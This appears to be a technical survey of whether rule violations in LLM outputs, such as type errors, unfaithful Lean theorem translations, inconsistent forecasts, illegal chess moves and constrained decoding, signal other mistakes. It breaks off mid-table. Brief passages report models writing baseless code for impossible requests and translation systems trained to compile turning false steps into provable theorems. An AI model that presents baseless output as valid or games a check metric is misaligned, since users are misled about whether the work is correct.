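In the ODEX results, an "error" must mean a program that stopped early, because counting every failed test as an error gives an impossible result. Pyright had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.43 on GPT-4's programs, 64.8% of which failed their tests. If all of those failures were errors, Pyright would have flagged 124% of the programs. If only programs that stopped early count, the error rate is 43% and Pyright flagged 82%. The table uses this second definition and calculates lift as precision divided by the share of programs that stopped early.

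| | DS-1000, Pyright | DS-1000, Mypy | ODEX, Pyright | ODEX, Mypy | BigCodeBench, Pyright | BigCodeBench, Mypy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma2 2B | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Granite 3B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

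Pyright's flags can help predict failures in one setting but not in another. On DS-1000, 27% of all Claude 3's programs failed to run, compared with 61% of those Pyright flagged. On ODEX, Pyright flagged 82% of GPT-4's programs that failed and also 82% of those that ran, so its flags were uninformative. Miranda-Pena and colleagues trace some of the false alarms on ODEX to the way programs import `datetime`, the name of both a Python module and a class inside it.

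Programs that Mypy flagged were sometimes less likely to fail than programs overall. On BigCodeBench, 21% of Claude 3's programs failed to run, compared with 16% of those that Mypy flagged. In such cases, most of Mypy's objections were to code that worked, which makes them false rejections rather than violations.

The low lift for Granite 3B on DS-1000 is misleading. Two-thirds of the model's programs failed to run, so the lift could not have exceeded 1.5. Pyright's flags on Granite's programs were right 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio, which does not have this limit, was nearly 10 for Granite and about 4 for Claude 3.

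Even a high lift here is weak evidence about other bugs. A call to a nonexistent function usually stops a program, so Pyright may predict the failure simply by finding its cause. The quality of the rest of the program becomes clear only after the call is fixed.

### What happens after a repair

Miranda-Pena and colleagues made such repairs for a different purpose. They asked another model, o3-mini, to fix each program that failed to run, using its error message. For Claude 3 on DS-1000, this raised the share of programs that ran from 73.1% to 82.3%, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 42.7% to 44.3%. This means 17% of the newly running programs passed their tests (1.6 of 9.2 percentage points), compared with 58% of the programs that ran without repair.

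The table gives the same calculation for every model and problem set. It assumes that the programs that already ran stayed as they were.

| Share correct | DS-1000, ran at first | DS-1000, ran after repair | ODEX, ran at first | ODEX, ran after repair | BigCodeBench, ran at first | BigCodeBench, ran after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 58% | 17% | 63% | 41% | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 19% | 62% | 76% | 58% | 40% |
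| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 14% | 60% | 60% | 51% | 44% |
| Gemma2 2B | 13% | 12% | 48% | 56% | 20% | 37% |
| Granite 3B | 26% | 14% | 39% | 40% | 34% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49% | 13% | 58% | 58% | 54% | 55% |

On DS-1000, a failure to run was a strong sign that a program had other faults, except for Gemma2 2B, whose programs were rarely correct anyway. On ODEX, repaired programs were about as good as the rest for most models, and better for GPT-4. On BigCodeBench, repaired programs were somewhat worse than the rest for the three larger models and no worse for the small ones. Some of the percentages come from very few programs. Claude 3's 41% on ODEX, for example, represents fewer than 20 programs.

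The method of repair does not explain the contrast between problem sets. When o3-mini also received Pyright's report, 22% of the newly running programs were correct for Claude 3 on DS-1000, compared with 72% for GPT-4 on ODEX. These repairs covered every kind of failure, though, not just type errors and invented functions.

Task difficulty may be a common cause that explains part of the gap on DS-1000. DS-1000's instructions average 872 characters, compared with 88 for ODEX. A short request may need only one or two library calls, so little else can go wrong once those are right.

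It is less clear that difficulty makes violations more common. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran the checker Pylint on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for problems at three levels of difficulty. Pylint has a category for definite mistakes that may stop a program, and seven of eight leading models from different developers averaged more of these per program on hard problems than on easy ones. But the programs for hard problems were three to four times as long. Dividing their averages by program length gives fewer mistakes per line on hard problems for six of the eight models, about the same number for OpenAI's o3, and more only for Qwen3. Hard problems seem to have produced more violations mainly because they needed more code.

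A repair can also stop the error without making the program do what it was meant to do. In one DS-1000 problem, a model had to draw a chart with horizontal lines and used an argument, `use_line_collection`, that the plotting function did not accept. Deleting the argument would make the program run, but the lines would still be vertical.

A repair can also fix more than the error it was meant to fix. For Gemma2 2B on BigCodeBench, 37% of repaired programs were correct, compared with 20% of those that ran without repair. Gemma2 2B is a very small model, so o3-mini probably fixed other mistakes as well. It may have done the same for GPT-4 on ODEX.

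The causes of failure also differed. In the sample the researchers examined by hand, vague instructions caused 37% of the failures on ODEX and 34% on BigCodeBench, but only 1% on DS-1000. If a model has to guess whether its program will receive a table or a plain list, a wrong guess isn't evidence that the rest of its code is bad. This fits the results in the table, where the warning was strong only on DS-1000, the problem set with clear instructions.

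Without a comparison of minimally repaired and unrepaired programs for the same problem, it is safest to distrust a program that fails to run on a long, well-specified task, even after it is repaired.

### Code that runs but makes false claims

A program with no violations can still be baseless. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that no program could satisfy. Some requests named a library or setting that did not exist. Others contradicted a theorem, such as a request to count the distinct items in an endless stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. In 54% of cases, the models wrote baseless code instead of pointing out the problem.

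The type of request largely determined whether a checker could have caught a baseless answer. When the request involved something nonexistent, 77% of the baseless answers tried to install, import or call it, which would cause an error. When the request was theoretically impossible, only 4% would have caused such an error, and 80% used real functions and ran but did not work as described. Across all baseless answers, 47% would have caused an error of this kind, and 43% used real functions and ran but did not work as described.

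For theoretical impossibilities, the rate of baseless answers fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest. For nonexistent features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This agrees with the distinction Kalai and colleagues draw between regular patterns and arbitrary facts. Invented functions are therefore likely to remain common for some time, even in models whose reasoning is otherwise sound.

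Dasu and colleagues also found that differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in results, while differences between models explained only 15%. Inventions in this set of deliberately impossible requests were therefore mostly a sign of a bad request.

### Theorems that mean something else

Formal mathematics has the strictest type checkers. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a type can express a whole theorem, and a proof is code of that type. If the code passes the type check, the proof is correct. But a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and when a model translates a theorem from English into Lean, the type checker can't verify that the Lean version means the same thing. Researchers call a translation faithful if it does.

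The extreme value theorem states that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as all numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends.) A faithful version in Lean could look like this:

```lean
theorem extreme_value (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (continuous : ContinuousOn f K) :
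    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

The last line means that K contains a point x such that, for every point y in K, f(y) is at most f(x). The word "sorry" takes the place of a proof. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compare this theorem with two unfaithful versions. The first leaves out the assumption that K is nonempty:

```lean
theorem extreme_value_2 (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
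    (compact : IsCompact K)
    (continuous : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

This is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no point at all. The English sentence doesn't mention the condition either, since mathematicians take it for granted. The second unfaithful version keeps every assumption but reverses the order of "there is" and "for every":

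```lean
theorem extreme_value_3 (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (continuous : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

Now x can be a different point for each y, and choosing x = y always works. The statement is therefore true of every function, whether or not it is continuous or has a maximum.

All three versions pass the type check. Trying to prove them would expose the second, which has no proof, but not the third, which is very easy to prove. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports cruder failures, including a file that compiled even though it defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "True".

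Mohammad and Sheikh made many such changes automatically and found that the type check caught only 11.4% of the altered statements. It caught 31% of changes to the type of a number or other object, but at most 7% of any other kind. Most of the changes were bound to pass because they were small and the original statements were correct, whereas models' own mistakes can be much easier to catch.

### How often are statements that compile faithful?

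In early work, failing the type check was the most obvious problem. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier systems whose translations passed only 4% to 57% of the time, and notes that the rejected translations were often only slightly wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o write 50 versions of each statement, discarded those that failed the check, and chose the one most similar to the others. This raised accuracy from 31.0% to 45.1%. In their tests, choosing by similarity without the type check was little or no better than generating a single answer.

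This comparison is between answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain the gain. But a statement that fails the type check is wrong by definition, and discarding it allows the model to replace it with one that might be right. The gain is therefore no evidence that ill-typed statements contain more errors of other kinds.

Across 65 combinations of model and method, Poiroux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.655 between the share of statements that passed the type check and the share that people judged correct. They consider this too weak for comparing systems. Training can also raise one without the other. On research-level mathematics, fine-tuning a model named Llemma 7B on a collection of translated problems increased the share that passed from 5% to 23%. The share that a program could prove equivalent to the correct statement fell from 2.8% to 1.1%. (That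 program misses about half of all correct translations, so the true shares were probably higher.)

More recent systems pass the check far more often. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two other models each scored it at least 9 out of 10. The best system was a version of GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and see the compiler's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled and 57.7% counted as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 that compiled but did not count as faithful, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

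In the same study, Zhang and colleagues in effect tested repair by switching the system's tools on and off. Access to the compiler's messages accounted for most of the increase in statements that compiled. Nearly half of that increase consisted of unfaithful statements, compared with about a third of all the system's statements that compiled. Statements that compiled only with the compiler's help therefore seem to have been less faithful than the rest, just as repaired programs were worse on DS-1000. The possible reasons are the same. The statements may have been harder to translate, or the model may have got them to compile by changing their meaning.

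The results are very different for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements in a single attempt, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each. Two other models reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 did not accept, and they classified only 4 as wrong. GPT-5.2 had misjudged most of the rest.

By subtraction from these figures, about 23 of the two models' 454 translations did not compile. If we ignore errors the judge missed, the type check caught about 85% of the wrong translations, compared with 29 of 83, or 35%, for the older system with tools. The stronger models made far fewer subtle mistakes, so most of their remaining mistakes were ones the type check could catch. The opposite happened with invented Irish words, where the stronger model's mistakes were harder to detect. Which kind of error disappears first evidently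 depends on the task.

Textbook theorems are true, however, and a model biased toward true statements may translate false ones badly. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) altered 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematical problems to make each one false. A faithful translation of a false step would also be false, but systems trained specially for translation often turned these steps into theorems that could be proved. One system changed an unknown x from a real number to a whole number in a step that assumed 3^x = 5. No whole number satisfies that assumption, so any conclusion followed from it.

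Among the specially trained systems, Goedel produced usable statements most often and did best on true steps. But on the three harder sets of problems, it also turned false steps into true theorems most often. Cornish and colleagues found that general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this significantly less often. Training a system to produce statements that compile and have proofs may have taught it to correct errors it should have preserved.

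Looking for proofs of two different answers can expose some unfaithful statements that pass the type check. If a problem has only one answer, a faithful translation cannot be provable with two. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 12 candies shared among children who get 4 each. One translation required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. The method flagged at least 6.1% of the statements from open translation models and 1.8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rates of unfaithful statements are probably higher, because the method misses any for which the prover does not find two answers.

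## Do violation rates show which model is more accurate?

A hospital choosing between two models rarely has the correct answers for its own letters, but it can count how often each model's output breaks the rules. Comparisons of a few models give little support for choosing by that count. Of three models that coded discharge summaries, the one that invented the most codes was not the least accurate, and the ranking of four retrosynthesis models depended on the measure used. Researchers have compared more models in forecasting and chess, where they can judge the answers against actual events or a strong chess program.

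### Correlation between models and within one

Newer and larger models tend to be better at many things, so their rates of violations and other errors can fall together even if the two are unrelated within any one model's output. Suppose three models have the following rates, and that violations and other errors are independent within each model.

| | Outputs with a violation | Outputs with another error |
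|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 40% |
| Model B | 4% | 25% |
| Model C | 1% | 10% |

Across the three models, the correlation between violation rate and error rate is above 0.99, and ranking the models by violation rate puts them in the correct order of accuracy. But the chance of another error stays at 40% when one of Model A's outputs contains a violation.

Mixing equal numbers of outputs from all three would still create a link, just as mixing easy and hard inputs does. Another error would occur in 33% of the outputs with a violation, compared with 25% of all outputs. In general,

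covariance over all outputs = average covariance within models + covariance between the models' rates.

The first term is zero here, so the second term accounts for the whole link. A study that pools several models therefore can't show that a violation in a particular output is a warning about that output.

In this example, general ability is the common cause of low violation rates and high accuracy, so the violation rate is useful for choosing a model only if it predicts accuracy on the task better than the test scores developers already publish.

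### Forecasts that must add up

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2028, but some sets of forecasts can't all be right, whatever happens. If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one number is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that break such rules less often also make better forecasts.

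They measure the size of a violation by imagining that the model has to trade at its own probabilities. A trader who moves the price of a question from q to p receives ln p − ln q if the answer turns out to be yes, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it turns out to be no. If the model's prices are 0.5 for the event and 0.6 against it, the trader can move them to about 0.45 and 0.55, with these results:

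event happens: ln(0.45/0.5) + ln(0.45/0.4) ≈ 0.01

event does not happen: ln(0.55/0.5) + ln(0.55/0.6) ≈ 0.01

Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a violation as the largest profit a trader can guarantee whatever the outcome, and they count 0.01 or more as a failed check. Prices of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of only about 0.0001, so small fluctuations pass. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 miss the required total of 1 by 0.1 and give a profit of 0.057.

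The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The models answered each question separately, so they could not adjust one forecast to fit another. The test used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a separate set of 1,000 from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and their outcomes were known by the time of the analysis.

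Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, because very bad forecasters would have made the link between consistency and accuracy look stronger. The table shows the correlation between the average size of a forecaster's violations and its Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

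| Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
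| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only one correlation exceeds 0.9, and the same check reaches 0.71 on the news questions. The simplest rule, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1, has a negative correlation on those questions. Some results also depend on how violation size is calculated. With a second measure, based on standard deviations, the last of the ten rules has a correlation on the forecasting-site questions of 0.77 instead of 0.20.

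These estimates are rough because there were few forecasters, and several of them shared a model. With a dozen independent forecasters, for example, a measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. One high correlation among ten checks could also easily be luck. But both rules that multiply conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions, which is harder to explain by chance.

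Those rules may work better because a forecaster can't satisfy them by answering 50% to everything. That strategy requires no knowledge of the world, yet it satisfies seven of the ten rules. It breaks only the two multiplication rules (0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5) and the rule for "B and not A". These three rules have the highest correlations on the news questions, and the two multiplication rules have the highest on the other set.

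Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found correlations of 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks together had a slightly stronger correlation than MMLU on both sets, and the multiplication rules had a much stronger one. This suggests that violations can indicate something about forecasting beyond general ability, although MMLU is only one measure of ability and cannot distinguish between two forecasters that use the same model.

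### Making a forecaster more consistent

If inconsistency caused bad forecasts, removing it should improve them. Paleka and colleagues built a program that sends a model a question and some related ones, then replaces the model's answers with the trader's prices. They applied it to GPT-4o mini, using the rules about opposites, reworded questions and expected evidence (the last of the ten). Some versions repeated the correction up to four times.

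The corrected forecasters broke the chosen rules less often, with the largest gain for opposites. But they did not reliably do better on other rules or make more accurate forecasts.

The gain might be small because the trader's guaranteed profit equals the improvement in the two forecasts' combined logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy. For 0.5 and 0.6, that is only 0.01. The correction also doesn't take into account which forecast was wrong. If the event happens, moving its probability from 0.5 to 0.45 makes that forecast worse.

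The experiment therefore shows that a model's violation rate can fall without its accuracy improving, and that the rate would stop being a useful way to compare models if developers optimised it directly. The experiment is weaker evidence about the multiplication rules, which had tracked accuracy best, because the researchers did not use those rules in the correction.

### Consistency in chess

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports similar checks on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using chess positions. Chess programs evaluate a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers meaning White is ahead. If you exchange the two sides' pieces, flip the board and let the other player move, the evaluation must keep its size and change its sign. This rule resembles the one for an event and its opposite.

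The researchers compared six models' evaluations with those of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. On four of their tests, the ranking by consistency matched the ranking by accuracy except that the top two models swapped places (a rank correlation of 0.94). GPT-5.1 was the most consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most accurate. Even the most accurate model was off by an average of 330 centipawns, more than the usual value of a knight.

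Another test was too hard for the models to show which was more accurate. Turning a board without pawns by 180 degrees does not change who is winning, but no model scored the original and turned positions within 300 centipawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs. The models often declared the turned position illegal. Depending on the model, only 32 to 366 pairs received two ordinary scores, so a model's average could look good because it excluded most of the pairs.

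### Illegal moves and playing strength

An illegal move is a simpler violation, because one answer is enough to detect it. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in at least 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves. They forfeited a game after three faulty responses at one step, or after ten steps without a move. The faults included illegal moves and, more often, responses that the software couldn't read.

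Models trained to reason at length forfeited 24% of their games on average and won 45%, while other models forfeited 72% and won less than 1%. However, forfeits count as losses, so a high forfeit rate limits how many games a model can win. A fairer comparison leaves out forfeited games and scores the rest, with half a point for a draw.

Counting only completed games can reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-4 never forfeited and scored 45%. DeepSeek-R1 forfeited 58% of its games and scored 32% overall, but it scored 77% in the 13 games it completed. Those games may have been easier than the ones it forfeited, and 13 games is a small sample.

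Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Kolasani and colleagues combined DeepSeek-R1 with two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini and had GPT-4.1 turn their suggestions into a final answer. The combination completed every game and scored 63%. GPT-4.1 alone scored 44% and GPT-4.1 Mini alone scored 30%, so DeepSeek-R1 probably contributed skill that its forfeits had hidden.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, measured legality and quality separately. They asked models for the best move in 1,000 positions, without a list of legal moves, and checked whether each answer was among Stockfish's top three. An illegal move evidently counts as a miss, so the last column of the table is the top-three rate divided by the legal-move rate, which gives the share of legal moves that were in the top three. A player that picks legal moves at random finds one of the top three about 15% of the time.

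| Model | Legal | In the top three | In the top three, if legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 62.0% | 63% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 36.0% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 87.6% | 20.2% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 40.5% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 23.7% | 29% |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 78.0% | 24.8% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 29.3% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 18.2% | 27% |
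| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.5% | 12.9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 17.0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 16.9% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 2.1% | 21% |

Models that made fewer illegal moves generally chose better legal ones. The exception is Qwen3-8B-Chess, which ranks third for legality but tenth for the quality of its legal moves. Liu and colleagues had trained this small model on chess, partly by rewarding legal moves. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.66 with this model and 0.85 without it, so legality was a fairly good guide to quality among the models that had not been trained this way.

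Liu and colleagues also let the models play each other, but the ratings from these complete games are less useful for this comparison. The six models that competed in the ordinary modes without a list of legal moves lost 103 games, 83 of them by forfeit, so their ratings largely measure how well they keep to legal moves.

The games also don't show whether illegal moves are a warning sign within one model. Across all players, 5.5% of attempted moves were illegal when at least 24 pieces were on the board, compared with 1.6% when there were 12 or fewer. Simpler positions or a change in the mix of players could explain the difference. One very weak model, Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, forfeited 28 games, and its lost games lasted four moves on average, so it hardly appears in the later positions.

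### Fewer illegal moves, but not better ones

Giving a model a list of the legal moves removes most illegal moves without making the model a stronger player. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the list raised GPT-4.1's share of legal moves from 68.4% to 98.2%, but its share of top-three moves fell from 28.4% to 25.0%. If GPT-4.1 had only replaced its illegal moves with random legal ones, its share of top-three moves should have risen to about 33%, so the list evidently made some of its other choices worse.

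The result varied between versions. When the prompt also included earlier moves in the same notation as the list, the share in the top three rose slightly, from 26.2% to 29.0%. The list more clearly hurt performance on puzzles. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of about 1,000 chess puzzles without the list and 7.2% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 19.9% to 14.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models often skip the analysis when they have a list to choose from. In one position, Qwen3-235B picked a move from the list without reasoning, but when it had no list, it compared several candidates and found a better one.

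Another of their measures seems to contradict this. It compares the expected result of the chosen move with the average for all legal moves, and it rose from 6% to 21% above average. But an illegal move counts as 100% below average, so much of the improvement comes from removing illegal moves. Among legal moves alone, GPT-4.1's advantage fell from about 48% to 24%. Part of that fall is expected because, with the list, GPT-4.1 also made legal moves in positions it had handled poorly.

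### When almost every output is valid

Violation rates are least useful for comparing models that rarely break the rules. In Kolasani and colleagues' games against the random player, 17 of the 44 models never forfeited, yet the scores of those 17 ranged from 44% to 100%.

A model with no forfeits in 30 games could still have a true forfeit rate of up to about 10%, with 95% confidence. Detecting small differences between low rates also takes many outputs. A tester needs about 200 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a violation rate of 10% from one of 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, and about 23,500 from each to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

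Even a precise violation rate may be a poor measure of quality. In the ChessArena games where models were given a list of legal moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each made illegal moves in 0.5% of their attempts. But Gemini's rating was 266 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 80% against DeepSeek-V3. In a more extreme example from 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes. Almost all the turns it produced were legal, but the street map implied by its routes was incoherent.

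Rates from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives models a list of legal moves and allows up to ten retries before a model loses. ChessArena allows five retries, and some of its players get no list of legal moves. The same model could therefore forfeit often on one benchmark and never on another.

A harder test can produce enough violations to compare models again, but it may measure a different ability. In ChessArena's "blindfold" mode, models see only the earlier moves and have to work out the board themselves. Without a list of legal moves, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking's share of legal moves fell from 91% to 44%, below DeepSeek-V3's 79%. But 30% of its legal moves were in the top three, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3.

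## What does constrained decoding do to the warning?

Constrained decoding lets a developer cut a model's violation rate to zero without retraining it. The method blocks every token that would break a rule, so every finished output passes the checker. A hospital that used it for diagnosis codes would no longer see invented codes, but it would also lose any warning those codes gave about the rest of the letter, unless the software recorded what it blocked.

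### How the blocking works

At each step, the software works out which tokens can legally come next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, a legal token's new probability is

p(t) / F,

where F is the total probability of all the legal tokens. The remainder, 1 − F, is the rejected mass, which is the probability the model gave to the blocked tokens.

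Suppose a model is filling in a hospital form from a letter, and the field "smoker" accepts only "true" or "false". The letter doesn't mention smoking, and the model gives "unknown" a probability of 50%, "true" 30% and "false" 20%. The software blocks "unknown" and raises the other two to 60% and 40%. The form will be valid either way, but it won't show that the model's most likely answer was "unknown".

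Constrained decoding needs a checker that can tell whether at least one continuation would make an unfinished output valid. An ordinary checker judges finished outputs and would reject most half-written ones. For example, when CodeLlama 34B began passing a number to `parseInt`, the checker by Mündler and colleagues blocked the comma after the number but allowed `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. CodeLlama then finished the program correctly. Tokens complicate the check, as *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, because a parser reads symbols such as names and brackets, but a single token may contain several symbols or only part of one.

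Developers can write the rules in several ways. Regular expressions describe flat patterns such as dates, and context-free grammars can also describe nesting, such as brackets inside brackets. JSON Schema specifies the fields of a JSON object and the type of each. The software can store a closed list of permitted items in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two items first differ. A context-free grammar can't express type rules, so Mündler and colleagues wrote their own checker for part of TypeScript.

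*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) names XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines as tools that do the blocking. vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models, also support constrained decoding, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer it. Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of a finished output. The model may never finish, and what it writes may be wrong.

### How blocking changes the answer

Blocking also changes how often the valid outputs appear. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Without blocking, only 1% of the answers that start with A are valid, while all of the answers that start with B are valid.

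Out of 1,000 unconstrained attempts, 900 start with A, and 9 of those are valid. The other 100 start with B, and all of them are valid. If the software discards the invalid attempts, 100 of the remaining 109, or 92%, start with B. If it instead blocks invalid tokens during generation, it allows both A and B as the first token because each has at least one valid continuation. The model therefore still starts with A 90% of the time, and the software then forces it into one of the rare valid endings.

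Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula for a valid output of T tokens:

P(output with blocking) = P(output) / (F₁ × F₂ × … × F_T).

Discarding invalid outputs divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, 0.109 in this example, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Blocking distorts them because it divides by a number that depends on the path, 0.01 for outputs that start with A and 1 for outputs that start with B. If the software blocked the same share of probability along every path, there would be no distortion.

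Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, give the example of a shop that sells soccer gloves and used soccer shoes, but no new soccer shoes. A customer asks for something related to soccer shoes. The model gives "soccer" a 60% probability as the first word, mainly because "shoes" is likely to follow. After "soccer", the software blocks "shoes", leaving only "gloves". This raises the probability of soccer gloves from 6% to 60%, but that of used soccer shoes, the better recommendation, only from 32% to 36%.

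The distortion can occur even when the model gives every output the same probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) and *AdapTrack* (2025) both describe a model that writes strings of five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A string that starts with 1 can continue in any way, but one that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so 00000 should make up one in 17 of the valid outputs, but with blocking it makes up half of them.

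### Correcting the distortion

Grammar-aligned decoding aims to produce valid outputs in the same proportions as free sampling with the invalid ones discarded. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that this requires one extra quantity at each step, the "expected future grammaticality" c. This is the probability that the output will turn out valid if the model continues freely from that point. The correct probability of the next token is

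p(t) × c(text so far + t) / c(text so far).

This gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or 8%, for A and 0.1 × 1 / 0.109, or 92%, for B. Ordinary blocking in effect treats c as 1 for every legal token, however unlikely a valid ending is.

Calculating c exactly requires considering every possible continuation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) calculates it exactly for some simple grammars, such as balanced brackets. For other grammars, a method called ASAp starts with values of c that are too high and lowers them whenever a sample runs into an invalid continuation. *AdapTrack* reports that, on four test sets, its method came significantly closer to the correct distribution than ASAp or ordinary blocking did. On two of those sets, ASAp was no better than ordinary blocking.

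Ye and colleagues use the rejected mass to make the correction. Their program generates an output with blocking and accepts it with probability F₁ × F₂ × … × F_T; otherwise, it tries again. In the A/B example, it accepts 1% of the outputs that start with A and all that start with B, which restores the correct proportions. This takes about nine attempts on average, no fewer than discarding invalid outputs would. But every attempt is valid, so the program can stop after a fixed number of attempts and pick one, giving more weight to outputs with less rejected mass.

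A different approach is to train the model so that the software has less to block. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and reports results 9.8 points better on average than blocking alone across three tasks and three model sizes.

These corrections restore the model's original relative probabilities for valid outputs, which are not necessarily right. They improve accuracy only if the paths that often end in violations are also worse in other ways. That may have been true of Skinnider's molecules, which the SELFIES notation forced to be valid.

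### Malformed answers that were right

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 short problems twice, once with a prompt that asked for JSON and once with software that blocked anything outside the required JSON schema. Blocking raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

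Whether blocking removed a useful warning depends on whether malformed outputs were wrong more often than valid ones. Without blocking, 19.5% of valid outputs were right (12.0% of all outputs), compared with 20.0% of malformed outputs (7.7% of all outputs). A malformed output was therefore wrong about as often as a valid one, so its lift was 1. The same calculation for each type of problem gives very different results.

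| Problem | Valid without blocking | Right, if valid | Right, if malformed | Right with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
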